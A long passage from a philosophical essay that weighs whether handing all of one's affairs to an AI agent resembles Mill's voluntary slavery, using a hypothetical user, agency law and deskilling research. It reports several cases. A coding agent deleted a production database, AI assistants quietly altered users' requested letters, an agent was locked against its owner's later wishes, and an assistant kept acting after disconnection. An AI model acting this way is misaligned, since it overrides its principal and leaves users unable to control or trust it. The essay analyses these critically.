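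The unreviewed arrangement is harder to judge. Premises 2 and 3 are true of it because the AI agent runs nearly everything and Ruth corrects nothing. Defenders will attack premise 4. Ruth could switch the AI agent off tonight, so in a sense she chooses every day not to. Someone who owns a piano and never plays it has not given it up. Ruth is clearly not a slave by Rothbard's test, and Ten would say that nobody is forcing anything on her.

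Ruth's staying gives this defense little support. The deckhand knows how cold the boat is, but Ruth does not know which company insures her flat, and after two years she no longer considers whether to continue. We can infer only that nothing has gone wrong obviously enough for her to notice, which is much weaker evidence than Mill had in mind.

Still, the argument's conclusion that the user gives up her liberty in a single act, as Mill's slave does when he signs, is probably false in Ruth's case. She gives up the use of her liberty a day at a time, and she could resume using it on any day, provided she still knows how to run her affairs. Mill's argument gives no reason to treat her original decision as void, but it does remove the usual ground for assuming that the decision is working out well for her.

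The locked arrangement comes much closer to the slavery contract. By October, Ruth wants her accounts back and cannot have them, so her staying is no evidence that the arrangement suits her. With one act in March, she gave up almost every later choice about her money, her mail and her week. It would even be odd to call this delegation, because *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes an AI agent as "delegated" only while someone keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. If an owner sets the goals at the start and keeps no such authority, the AI agent counts as "autonomous", which here means that it answers to nobody. Ruth's AI agent would have stopped being her delegate in March, although it still pays her bills.

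Mill's remedy, that courts refuse to enforce the contract, does not help Ruth much either. It can free a slave because the master depends on that enforcement. Ruth's AI agent can keep her out without a court, so even if a judge declared the March instruction void, she still would not have the passwords.

Unlike a slave owner, the AI agent has no claim on Ruth's body or labor. She can live and work where she likes, and the money in the accounts is still spent on her. A closer comparison may be conservatorship, which Krook also discusses, in which a judge transfers a person's power to make decisions to a guardian who is supposed to act for that person's good. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to choreograph dances and tour the world. Unlike Spears, Ruth chose her arrangement,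 but in October she is in much the same position, because she is competent and yet shut out of her own affairs for her own good.

Someone might defend the lock by arguing that domination is sometimes acceptable. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere with us and we could not stop it. Luck suggests that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with something that interferes only when it is right to do so. In his main example, a friendly AI stops a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, from destroying alien civilizations.

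That example is about harm to others, which Mill would let anyone prevent. Ruth threatens nobody by asking for her own bank account. Luck also mentions that parents must be able to overrule their children, but he accepts that the justification for this does not extend to adults. The case for the lock therefore has to rest on Ruth's earlier wish. Unlike Odysseus, who was tied up for one stretch of sea, she set no limit on how long that wish should prevail.

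### A monk, a king and an investor

People have long handed over their decisions to other people, and we don't usually call it slavery. Any argument against total delegation to AI agents should also give sensible results when applied to delegation between people.

A monk promises more than Ruth does. Under *The Rule of Saint Benedict*, the sixth-century text that Benedictine monks follow, monks "no longer live by their own judgment" but by an abbot's decisions (Saint John's Abbey translation). A newcomer spends a year on trial, during which he is free to leave. He hears the whole rule read aloud after two months, again six months later and once more four months after that. After the year, he may not leave. He gives away all his possessions and does not have "even his own body at his disposal". If the abbot gives him a task beyond his strength, he may explain why he cannot do it, but he must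 obey if the abbot insists.

The monk's arrangement is closer to Mill's contract than anything Ruth does, even in the locked arrangement, because he has to take orders all day and she never takes any. Mill himself calls the individual Jesuit "the slave of his order" in *On Liberty*.

Most of us would hesitate to agree, partly because the abbot has to keep the same rule as everyone else. The monk also wanted a life of obedience, so obeying serves his own deepest goal. And Benedict seems to have expected some monks to leave, since he has the monastery store the clothes they arrived in.

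The Catholic Church has since made leaving much easier. Under the current code of canon law, novices may leave freely. Those who stay take temporary vows for three to six years, and when the vows expire they must ask to renew them or leave. Nobody can take perpetual vows without at least three years under temporary ones, and even then the Church can release them for very serious reasons. If a monk walks out, his superiors are supposed to look for him and help him return. After twelve months away he counts as dismissed and his vows lapse.

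A person can hand over nearly every decision, intending to do so for life, and keep the protection of Mill's principle as long as he can still end the arrangement. Delegating gradually also helps, because it gives him some experience to judge by. Ruth, by contrast, set up her lock in an afternoon, with no trial period and no way out.

Someone who delegates everything may keep the right to take back control but lose the ability to do so. Suppose a young king finds government dull and leaves it all to a regent, who makes the laws and appoints the ministers. For the first year the king is well served and could easily dismiss the regent. Twenty years later, every minister owes his job to the regent, and the king has no idea what is in the treasury. If he orders the regent's dismissal, he may find that nobody carries it out. Mill describes a similar problem in *On Liberty*. The Czar of Russia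 can send any of his officials to Siberia, but "he cannot govern without them", and they can veto any decree by not carrying it out.

The king has lost most of his power without acquiring a master. Critics fear roughly the same for Ruth in the unreviewed arrangement. That is a real loss, but "slavery" is a poor description of it. Ruth could also regain control more easily than the king, because her AI agent would give back her accounts if she asked, while the regent's ministers have careers to protect and may resist. And much of our contempt for an idle king comes from his failure to give his subjects the decent government he owes them. Ruth's clients and her cousin may have some complaint against her, but the affairs she neglects are mostly her own.

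The number of decisions a person hands over can't be what separates delegation from slavery. People routinely give money managers full discretion over their investments, and nobody thinks of this as slavery. Mill would be especially unlikely to object, since the only contracts he thought might allow no freedom to withdraw were those about money. A money manager handles only one part of a client's life, but the client could also have a lawyer, a secretary, a housekeeper and a doctor, and do whatever they recommend. Rich people have lived like this for centuries, and others have envied their freedom.

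There are two reasons to be more careful with an AI agent than with a household staff. First, Green observes that human helpers still know how to do their jobs and can explain what they do, which we cannot take for granted with AI. Second, when members of a staff disagree, they have to let their employer decide. For example, the money manager may want her to sell the house, while the housekeeper says that living in a flat would make her employer miserable. A single AI agent that runs everything can resolve such conflicts itself, and she may never hear about them.

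The money manager also shows where Mill would allow regulation. In *On Liberty*, he writes that people should be free to run their own affairs as they please, but should not have the same freedom when they act for someone else, on the pretext that the other person's affairs are their own. He had husbands and fathers in mind, and thought the state should closely watch any power it lets one person have over others. The same reasoning applies to a provider whose AI agent books the hotels that pay the provider a commission. Stopping this is not paternalism toward Ruth, because it restricts what the provider does with her affairs and leaves her own choices alone.

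### The objection to the word "slavery"

Many people will find the comparison with slavery offensive. Writers on technology use the word "slave" freely. The Ethics Centre's *We are turning into subscription slaves* applies it to customers of streaming services and other platforms, and suggests that the best slave is one who does not notice the chains. But actual slaves knew they were enslaved. Their owners could beat them, sell them and take their children. A woman who pays $20 a month for an AI agent to answer her email is not in a comparable position, and calling her a slave trivializes slavery.

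Mill was discussing people who chose slavery, but historically the people who sold themselves seldom had much choice. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* collects many examples. Self-sale driven by poverty was a major source of slaves in China, Japan and Russia, according to the sociologist Orlando Patterson. In early nineteenth-century India, some laborers bound themselves to lifelong service in return for the cost of their weddings. Fourteenth-century Scottish law let a free man give up his liberty in court, and he could not recover it as long as he lived. The article argues that agreeing to be a slave does not make the slavery voluntary when the alternative is destitution, whereas Ruth's alternative to delegating is doing her own paperwork.

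The usual reply is that the comparison borrows only the logical form of Mill's argument and doesn't imply that Ruth suffers as slaves did. The argument concerns someone who uses her freedom once in a way that prevents her from using it again, which a comfortable person could do as well as a starving one. Mill meant his reasons to apply well beyond slavery.

Reserving the word "slavery" for people enslaved by force also carries a danger. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* traces that restriction to eighteenth-century abolitionists, who stressed kidnapping and violence because these made the slave trade impossible to defend. Before then, many people had seen no contradiction in choosing to be owned. The new definition drew attention away from people who had agreed to terrible terms, a problem that campaigners against forced labor still face when workers have signed a contract.

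The reply is logically sound, and anyone discussing Mill's text has to use his example. But it also shows that the argument doesn't need the word "slavery", since none of its premises mentions it. The word is also misleading in practice. It leads people to look for a tyrant and signs of misery, when Ruth's AI agent might be obedient and Ruth cheerful while she loses track of her own life. Mill offers a better term in the same passage, where he says that the man who sells himself "abdicates his liberty". Kings who abdicate usually live in comfort afterwards, so "abdicate" fits Ruth's locked arrangement fairly well, and it doesn't diminish what people who were slaves suffered.

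## Whether the authority can be taken back in law and in practice

Someone who appoints a representative to act for her can nearly always dismiss him, even after promising not to. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rule. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its summaries of judge-made law. The representative, whom lawyers call an "agent", loses his authority when the person who appointed him tells him that she is withdrawing it, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The withdrawal takes effect once he has notice of it.

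Suppose a landowner hires a broker to sell a field on commission, promises him a year to do it, and dismisses him after a month. The broker can no longer sell the field, but he can sue her for what he has lost. According to the section *By Terms Of Original Agreement* in an old American textbook, the same is true when the parties have called the authority "irrevocable". The landowner can still take it back, but she may have to pay for breaking her promise.

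The main exception is a "power given as security". In the textbook's example, a lender advances $1,000 and receives, as security, the authority to collect certain debts owed to the borrower. The borrower cannot cancel this authority, because the lender holds it for his own protection. It ends when the borrower repays the loan or the lender gives it up. A shareholder can also give someone an irrevocable proxy to vote her shares, if the proxy meets the conditions in the relevant legislation. A representative's interest in earning his fee does not create an exception.

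Ruth's March instruction, in the locked arrangement, does not protect a lender or secure a debt. If she had given it to a nephew, her October message would have ended his authority, whatever she had told him in March. So agency law already contains something close to Mill's slavery exception, since a competent adult cannot irrevocably sign away control of her affairs just for her own good. The law gives people a little more freedom to change their minds than Mill did, because he made an exception for contracts about money.

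### Powers of attorney and loss of capacity

A power of attorney is a document that gives a representative authority to act. It can be limited to a single task, such as selling a house, but a general power of attorney covers nearly all of a person's property and business, and is the closest thing in ordinary law to total delegation. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, is the state's version of a model law that many states have adopted.

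The rules on incapacity are the most important ones for a person who delegates everything. Ordinary authority ends when the principal loses the mental capacity to do the act himself. A daughter who pays her father's bills would therefore lose her authority when dementia left him unable to pay them. A "durable" power of attorney avoids this by remaining in force after the principal loses capacity. In Michigan, a power is durable if the principal signs it before a notary or two witnesses, unless the document provides otherwise. The principal can also write it so that it takes effect only when he loses capacity, which a doctor or psychologist can certify.

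| Event | Ordinary authority | Durable power of attorney (Michigan) | Power given as security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal withdraws it | Ends once the representative has notice | Ends once the representative knows | Continues, unless the parties agreed otherwise |
| The principal loses capacity | Ends once the representative has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it | Continues | Continues |
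| The principal dies | Ends once the representative has notice | Ends once the representative knows | Continues if the duty it secures continues |
| Many years pass | Ends if circumstances show that the principal would no longer want it | Continues, unless the document sets a limit | Continues until the borrower meets the obligation |

Once the father has lost capacity, he generally cannot make a valid decision to withdraw the power. The law lets his daughter keep it, but imposes duties on her and ensures that someone else can stop her. She must act in good faith, follow his wishes as far as she knows them and keep reasonable records, and the document cannot excuse her from these duties. If a court appoints a conservator, she answers to the conservator as well, and the court can suspend or end her authority. Ruth is competent in October, so even a durable power would not have kept her out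 of her accounts.

### Whether an AI system can hold such a power

No country appears to let an AI system hold a power of attorney. Michigan's act defines the holder as a "person", which includes companies and other legal entities but not software. British law also treats agency as a relationship between two consenting persons, according to a law firm's article, *AI and agency law* (2025). Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reach the same conclusion about American law, arguing that software cannot consent to a relationship and that AI agents are tools.

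A company can hold a power of attorney, so an AI system might hold one indirectly by running a company that formally holds it. Brensing (2026), who argues for AI legal personhood, describes a pilot scheme that uses European limited companies, but the scheme is still under development.

Ruth's right to withdraw therefore comes mainly from her contract with the provider and her control over her own accounts. This leaves her with less protection than she would have against a human representative, who may have to repay any money of hers he spends after she dismisses him and may face prosecution. Fear of these penalties keeps most representatives honest, but it can't restrain software. Desai and Riedl point out, however, that an AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's computers accept the transaction, and they think technical controls of this kind may restrain it better than penalties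 restrain people. They are probably right about the simplest case, since a cancelled access code stops working, while a dismissed assistant might still persuade a bank clerk to let him use the account.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a new right for account holders to use AI agents to do what they can already do in their accounts by hand. They mainly ask whether a bank, shop or messaging service should be able to shut these agents out. They favor protecting access for agents that pass an independent test and letting platforms refuse the rest.

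Zhang and Xu say that the user must be able to take the authority back. She should be able to end the AI agent's access without closing her account. The agent's credentials should then stop working, any task under way should stop, and the provider should delete her data or keep it only for a limited time. They warn that without effective revocation, delegation would start to resemble handing over the account itself, which is in effect what Ruth did when she gave away her recovery codes. Their proposal would not protect total delegation, because they want users to give permission task by task. These requirements are policy suggestions, and the economic model in the same paper does not prove that they are the best ones.

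Existing products do not always let users take back the authority they have given. Instinct is a personal AI assistant that became popular with investors in the summer of 2026. In an opinion piece in *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) relays press reports that one tester received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account, and that another could not get his data deleted. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), completing a task may also include "engaging third parties on your behalf". Disconnecting Instinct does not cancel arrangements it has already made with them, such as a booking with a caterer.

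### The Czar and his officials

According to an official comment that Desai and Riedl quote from the Restatement, a principal's right of control presupposes that she can still assess her representative's work, instruct him and dismiss him. Lawyers presumably take this to mean legal capacity. But even if all the technical controls work, a person of sound mind could lose the ability to assess and instruct while keeping the ability to dismiss, and dismissal might then do her little good.

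Mill's Czar can banish his officials but in practice cannot govern without them. The example is part of a warning in *On Liberty* against letting the government do too much. Mill imagines a state that runs the banks, railways, insurance offices and universities, and employs nearly all the ablest people. The public comes to rely on the officials for everything and is "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience", to criticize them. Even a revolution changes little, because the new ruler has to give his orders to the same officials, "nobody else being capable of taking their place". Mill adds that the danger grows as the administration becomes more efficient and its staff more skillful.

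Mill contrasts this with peoples who are used to running their own affairs. His example is France, where so many men had served in the army, often as sergeants or corporals, that any uprising would include several people who could take charge.

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the Czar could not govern against his officials' will or without them. A well-made AI agent removes the first problem because it will stop when the user tells it to. The second remains if nobody else knows how to manage the user's affairs.

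### What the user no longer knows

If Ruth decides to end the unreviewed arrangement after five years, she can disconnect her accounts and leave the AI agent unable to act within hours. Her right to withdraw works, but she then has to find out what the agent was doing. She doesn't know which company insures her flat or which month a tax payment is due, and she has seen the translations that several clients are expecting only as calendar entries.

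A complete log would solve much of this, but there is some reason to doubt she would have one. Vogel runs EqualAI, which promotes good AI governance. It took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company, and they found the company's audit trails too thin to reconstruct what an AI agent had done. Vogel also cites the security firm Manifold's public record of AI agent incidents, which lists 59 since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. Somebody noticed and reported each of these incidents, whereas a woman who never checks might never notice a wrong payment.

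The most systematic evidence comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. From 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, they selected 695 in which something had gone wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They separated cases in which the user took part in each step from cases in which the AI took the lead. The same twelve kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but in different forms. When the AI took the lead, the incidents included cases where its actions could not be undone and cases where people had stopped supervising it while it was still working well. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database, and the company's founder learned of it only afterwards.

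Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the AI does between the points where she is involved. Their databases contain only reported failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen to people like Ruth. But the conclusion fits her case, where the reviewed and unreviewed arrangements differ even though the software and permissions are identical.

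### What the user can no longer do

Ruth may also have forgotten how to do the work. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to spot polyps during bowel examinations. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

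This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was not a randomized trial, and the centers carried out many more colonoscopies overall after the AI arrived, so heavier workloads may explain some of the drop.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, were asked to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half of them could use an AI assistant. This group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who simply had it write the code.

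Neither study involved an AI agent running someone's affairs. The Polish doctors got advice on a screen while they did the examination themselves, and the developers used a chat assistant. Ruth's loss of skill could therefore be larger or smaller than the studies found. She has had no practice for five years, but paying a gas bill is much easier than spotting a polyp, and she did it for decades before she delegated it. She would probably recover most of her skill within a few weeks.

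The prospects are worse for someone who delegates everything at nineteen. He has no old skill to recover, so Shen and Tamkin's developers are a better comparison for him than the doctors. He may also get less warning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on automation which found that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. Mill thought efficient officials had the same effect on the people they governed.

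### What the AI agent has learned

If Ruth doesn't want to run her own affairs again, she could switch to a different AI agent. But the new agent would start without what the old one has learned over five years, including that family comes before deadlines and that she puts up with one late-paying client because he gave her her first job.

European law gives people a right to data portability, which lets them take their data from one service to another. Zhang and Xu stress that moving data is different from letting software operate an account, and that a platform can allow the first while banning the second. Data portability may also be insufficient when a user changes AI agents. Ruth might receive a large file of messages and payments without the conclusions her old agent had drawn from them, or in a form that the new one can't use. Zhang and Xu want data deleted after revocation, which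 protects her privacy but could also destroy the only full account of how her affairs work, unless she copies it first.

It is hard to say how serious this is. A capable new AI agent could probably work out a lot from Ruth's old email in an afternoon, and she could tell it about her family. But she can correct its mistakes only on matters she still knows something about.

If she stays with the old AI agent, what it has learned about her may get in the way when she changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In one, six AI models each discussed a personnel decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee. After ten rounds, the executive reversed direction and asked for a letter to match, such as an offer to take the employee back. The models supplied a usable letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs,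 but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45, usually because it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote the letter every time, so the history had made the difference. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes the executive had not asked for, often an apology or a more conciliatory tone.

Yang's other experiment tested what people do when this happens. In it, 360 American adults imagined that they had put $10,000 into a startup and worked with a chat assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Then the lead investor pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter canceling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not tell them about the change. Forty-five of these 60 (75%) sent the letter.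 They were no more likely than people who received the right letter to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds.

The 75% figure probably overstates the problem. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they now wanted to suspend the investment, but so did 26 of the 60 people in a comparison group whose assistant had written exactly what they asked for, so many participants were evidently undecided already. The clearest failures are the other 11 of the 45, who sent a suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel.

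These results come from chat and may not carry over to AI agents. In the experiment with people, Yang wrote the assistant's replies in advance, the money was imaginary, and participants could not edit the letter. The first experiment used real models, but newer ones have since replaced several of them. Still, an AI agent that sends the letter itself would give Ruth even less chance to spot a change. If it quietly softened her instructions, it would have the same veto over them as the Czar's officials have over his decrees, even if it intended no disloyalty.

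Yang does not object when a user has asked the AI to hold her to a rule. One programmer, who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for some, it declined, and he was delighted. By this standard, Ruth's locked AI agent does nothing wrong in October, since she told it in March to ignore her. Under agency law the later instruction wins, which is a better answer here. The programmer could have found his code elsewhere in a few minutes, but Ruth has no other bank accounts.

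### What the AI agent has promised

Withdrawing authority does not cancel what a representative has already done with it. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to another city by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant uses a $150 courier, although the post would have cost $75. The boss has to pay because the choice was reasonable given the hurry and the lack of instructions. The law holds someone who grants wide discretion to reasonable uses of it, even if she later regrets granting it, and a total delegator grants about as much discretion as anyone can.

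Dismissing a human representative may not prevent new commitments. If Ruth fires an assistant and forgets to tell her clients, he may still be able to accept work in her name, because his "apparent authority" lasts as long as they reasonably believe he speaks for her. She therefore has to warn them, which requires knowing who they are.

Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The decision suggests that people may find it hard to disown what their software tells others, which could weaken a user's argument that she never agreed to a purchase and that the software made a mistake. According to Vogel, California now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted by itself. That may help a user seeking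 compensation from the provider, but it won't necessarily release her from a booking.

A person can be morally bound by a commitment even where the law would let her withdraw. Mill writes in *On Liberty* that when we lead someone to rely on us, by a promise or by our conduct, we take on obligations to him that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored". He thought these obligations should have little effect on our legal freedom to withdraw, but a great effect on whether we ought to. Suppose Ruth's AI agent has told a small publisher that she will translate all three volumes of a series, and the publisher has announced the dates. Ruth never decided to take the work, but she had told the agent to answer people and use its own judgment, and the publisher had no reason to doubt the reply. She probably owes the publisher at least the first volume, or serious help in finding another translator.

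### Plumbers, banks and breadth

Most of this is also true of Ruth's dependence on her plumber and her bank. She can't repair a boiler and doesn't know how her bank moves money. If depending on people whose work she can't do were enough to take away her freedom, she and everyone else would have lost theirs long before she had an AI agent.

This objection is right that being able to take authority back in practice cannot require being able to do everything oneself. It should be enough that Ruth could find someone else to do the work, tell them what she wants, and notice if they do it badly. She can do this with her plumber, because there are other plumbers and she can see whether the leak has stopped, and with her bank, because it has competitors and sends her statements. A good market in AI agents might therefore protect her better than relearning how to do her own accounts.

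The test is harder to pass when one AI agent handles many tasks. When a bookkeeper misses a payment, his client finds out from the bank's letter. If one agent keeps the books and also opens the mail, the warning goes to the agent that made the mistake. Ruth would also need her email, calendar and money to replace even a plumber, and she has handed all three over to the agent. She would also have to take everything back at once. If each of twenty tasks took two evenings to take back, she could easily spread the work over a couple of years, but she couldn't fit forty evenings in before a tax payment due on Friday.

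But breadth can also make the authority easier to take back. Ruth has only one place to look, while a person with a lawyer, a secretary and a money manager has to collect her affairs from three offices. If Ruth's AI agent is honest and still running, she can ask it for a list of every account, deadline and promise, with instructions for each. It could write a better handover in ten minutes than most people could in a month, which the Czar's officials would never have done for him. Even someone who has not checked anything for years may be able to get her affairs back fairly easily if the agent cooperates.

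She can't count on such a handover if she is leaving because she no longer trusts the AI agent, since she would have no good way to check the list. She also won't get one if someone else cuts the agent off first. Vogel reports that in October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said his bank would not allow unvetted outside AI agents into its systems, and the head of Schwab said his company was blocking unauthorized ones. If Ruth's bank did the same, she would have to manage her own money again without having decided to, starting with whatever she remembered.

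## What may be lost even when the authority can be taken back

Suppose Ruth's bank still gives her AI agent access, the agent gives her an honest handover whenever she asks, and she could resume running her own affairs within a week. Most of the worries about withdrawal would then disappear. Critics of total delegation could still say that her judgment is going unused, that what is done in her name is not really her doing, and that she lives at the mercy of a company. These objections can apply even if she is free to withdraw and happy with the results.

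### Judgment that goes unused

Mill's best-known argument for making one's own choices is in chapter III of *On Liberty*. He writes that perception, judgment, moral preference and the other human faculties "are exercised only in making a choice", and that like muscles they improve only with use. Someone who plans his own life has to observe, look ahead, gather information, decide, and keep to his decision. The more of his conduct he decides for himself, the more he uses these abilities. Mill concedes that a person could be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without them, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

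Ruth's affairs are in good order, but that doesn't answer Mill. When her AI agent turned down her cousin's invitation, it spared her the small discomfort of weighing family against a deadline. When she reviewed the agent's decisions, she did that weighing afterwards, on Sunday evening, but without the review she never does it.

Mill goes on to imagine "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He says it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for such machines, even the "starved specimens" of his own day. He is discussing the replacement of people, not predicting AI agents. He does not object to a farmer who lets a machine grow her corn, since the farmer is still there and may spend the afternoon reading. The passage supports the narrower point that people matter for more than their output. Even if an AI agent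 answered Ruth's mail better than she could, something of value might still be lost.

Mill was mainly attacking custom. He thought that people who do whatever is usual make no choice, and that by never following their own nature they end up with "no nature to follow". An AI agent could help with this by finding Ruth an unusual holiday she would never have dared to book, but it could also make it worse by filling the gaps in a vague instruction with whatever most people want.

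Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* applies chapter III of *On Liberty* to AI. It replies to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends "Choice Engines", AI systems that steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, while leaving every option open. Sunstein starts from Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best. If an AI system has a fuller record of a woman's medical history and spending than she remembers, that reason for leaving the choice to her gets weaker. *Brave New Nudge* replies that Mill also valued the practice of choosing, which better information does not replace. A woman who lets the system pick her car may well get a better one. If she lets it make every important decision for ten years, she can still overrule it, but she may no longer have the judgment to do so sensibly. The essay adds that the habit of deferring to a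 good system is the same habit that a manipulative one exploits.

Sunstein's argument weakens only the practical half of Mill's case against interference. It doesn't affect the other half, which Dworkin thought Mill needed to justify an absolute ban on interference.

The best reply on Ruth's behalf is that people can exercise their judgment without making every kind of decision themselves. She is a translator, and she spends her working day deciding which of four words is closest. Having a clerk pay the gas bill doesn't weaken anyone's character. Mill does say that people use their faculties in proportion to how much they decide for themselves, but he probably didn't mean the number of decisions. Deciding whether to move in with an ailing sister probably takes more judgment than five hundred renewals. The complaint is therefore weak against handing over bills but fairly strong against handing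 over replies to friends or the question of what one is saving for, and total delegation includes all three.

Even where the complaint is strong, Mill's rule against paternalism does not permit anyone to stop Ruth. In chapter IV he explicitly applies the rule to self-development, and says that nobody is "accountable to his fellow creatures" for it. Ruth's friends may press their advice on her even when she doesn't want it, but she is the final judge.

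A ban would also partly defeat its own purpose. Deciding what to delegate, and how far to trust the result, takes a good deal of judgment, and a law that made these decisions for Ruth would deprive her of that practice too. The slavery exception does not help the critic here, because it covers someone who gives up his liberty. Ruth has kept hers and is leaving some of her faculties idle, as people do when they watch television every evening.

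Mill does allow compulsion in two related cases. When a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, Mill thinks society may punish him for failing the family, but not for the extravagance. If Ruth had a son and left her AI agent to deal with his school's warnings without reading any of them, others could hold her to account for neglecting him. Mill also says that society has the whole of childhood to make people capable of rational conduct. He could consistently bar AI agents from running a fifteen-year-old's life, but not a nineteen-year-old's.

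### A condolence letter and an insurance renewal

Under the unreviewed arrangement, Ruth's AI agent renews the insurance on her flat in February. The same week, it learns from her mail that her old friend Irene's husband has died and sends Irene a warm letter signed "Ruth". Ruth sees neither the policy nor the letter. Did she renew the insurance, and did she write to Irene?

Under one influential group of theories, her autonomy would depend on whether she endorses the arrangement. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so when he takes it, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. On Frankfurt's view, as a teaching page from Pomona College summarizes it, a person's will is free if she can choose which of her desires moves her to act. Gerald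 Dworkin, whose criticism of Mill's slavery passage was discussed earlier, later developed a similar account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* places him among those who treat autonomy as a condition of the whole person and freedom as a matter of particular acts.

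Neither man was writing about assistants, but their reasoning extends easily to this case. If Ruth has thought about it and wants her affairs run this way, then what the AI agent does within the arrangement carries out her will, much as a standing order at the bank does, without her having to choose each step. On this view, both the renewal and the letter count as her own actions.

But Frankfurt argues that a person whose will is just as he would like it to be can still feel unfree, because he knows that the match is "not his own doing". Once Ruth has gone two years without looking at the log, any match between what the AI agent does and what she would want is due much more to the agent than to her.

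Koralus offers a more exact test. He thinks a judgment belongs to a person if she would still hold it after considering the questions she could reasonably be expected to face, even if she never actually asks them. For example, if he has stocked his fridge with care, he can eat whatever he finds there and still be acting on his own judgment, since he would choose much the same after thinking about his health and the bother of going shopping. If the fridge holds mainly cake and champagne, he would probably not stick with the easiest choice after considering those questions. Similarly, an insurance renewal that Ruth never saw can express her judgment, provided she would stick with it after asking about price and cover. But Koralus stocked the fridge himself. Once an AI agent has made Ruth's choices for years, her contentment with them is weaker evidence that they express her own judgment.

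The opposing view is that judgment and responsibility cannot pass to anyone else, whatever a person agrees to. David Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, recovers it from the history of arguments about slavery and monarchy. Defenders of both often appealed to consent. The Spanish jurist Francisco Suárez held in 1612 that a man may sell his liberty because he owns it, and that a whole people may do likewise, as Ellerman (2005), in *Translatio versus Concessio*, recounts. In 1859, the year of *On Liberty*, Louisiana passed a law allowing free Black people to select masters and become slaves for life. Opponents who only questioned whether the consent was real had no answer to a case in which it was. On Ellerman's account, the better answer went roughly as follows:

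1. A contract can transfer only what one person can really hand to another. Someone who lends a shovel stops using it, and the borrower starts.
2. Nobody can hand over his judgment or his responsibility for what he does. A slave who obeys an order has still decided to obey it.
3. The law recognizes this when the work is criminal. A servant who knowingly helps his master commit a robbery is guilty too, and he can't plead that he was only a tool.
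4. A contract that treats him as a tool when the work is lawful therefore rests on a fiction, and the law should not recognize it.

The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson gave an early version in the eighteenth century. He called a right inalienable where its transfer "cannot be made with any effect". Spinoza had already said that nobody can give up his own judgment, even by consent, but he admitted that a man's judgment can depend so heavily on someone else's words that it "may fitly be said to be ruled by him".

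Rothbard, whose test for slavery was force, shares part of this argument. He says in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that a man can sell his labor but cannot get rid of his own will, "which may change in future years", so nobody may enforce a sale of himself. Ellerman thinks Rothbard should go further. If a worker cannot hand over his actions for life, he can't hand them over for an afternoon either, so Ellerman would replace ordinary employment with firms that belong to the people who work in them. Many readers will take that conclusion as a sign that the argument contains a mistake. The mistake is probably in step 4, since a plumber who promises to fix a customer's boiler can keep that promise without anyone pretending that he is a tool.

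Whatever its merits against slavery, the argument applies differently to Ruth, because it depends on the fact that a person who obeys is still deciding. In explaining Rothbard, the Mises Institute's *Private Property's Philosopher* stresses that even under threat, I have to make up my own mind whether to comply. But when the AI agent renews the insurance, Ruth makes no decision. She has arranged for the renewal to happen without her judgment, which is possible and doesn't require transferring that judgment to anything.

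Ellerman would not necessarily object either. He separates alienating power from delegating it, a distinction medieval lawyers used in arguing whether the Roman people had given the emperor their power permanently or only lent it. A ruler who holds alienated power rules in his own name, while a delegate acts for the people who appointed him, and they can dismiss him. Ruth's AI agent acts in her name and she can dismiss it, so by this standard she is delegating her power unless she chooses the locked arrangement.

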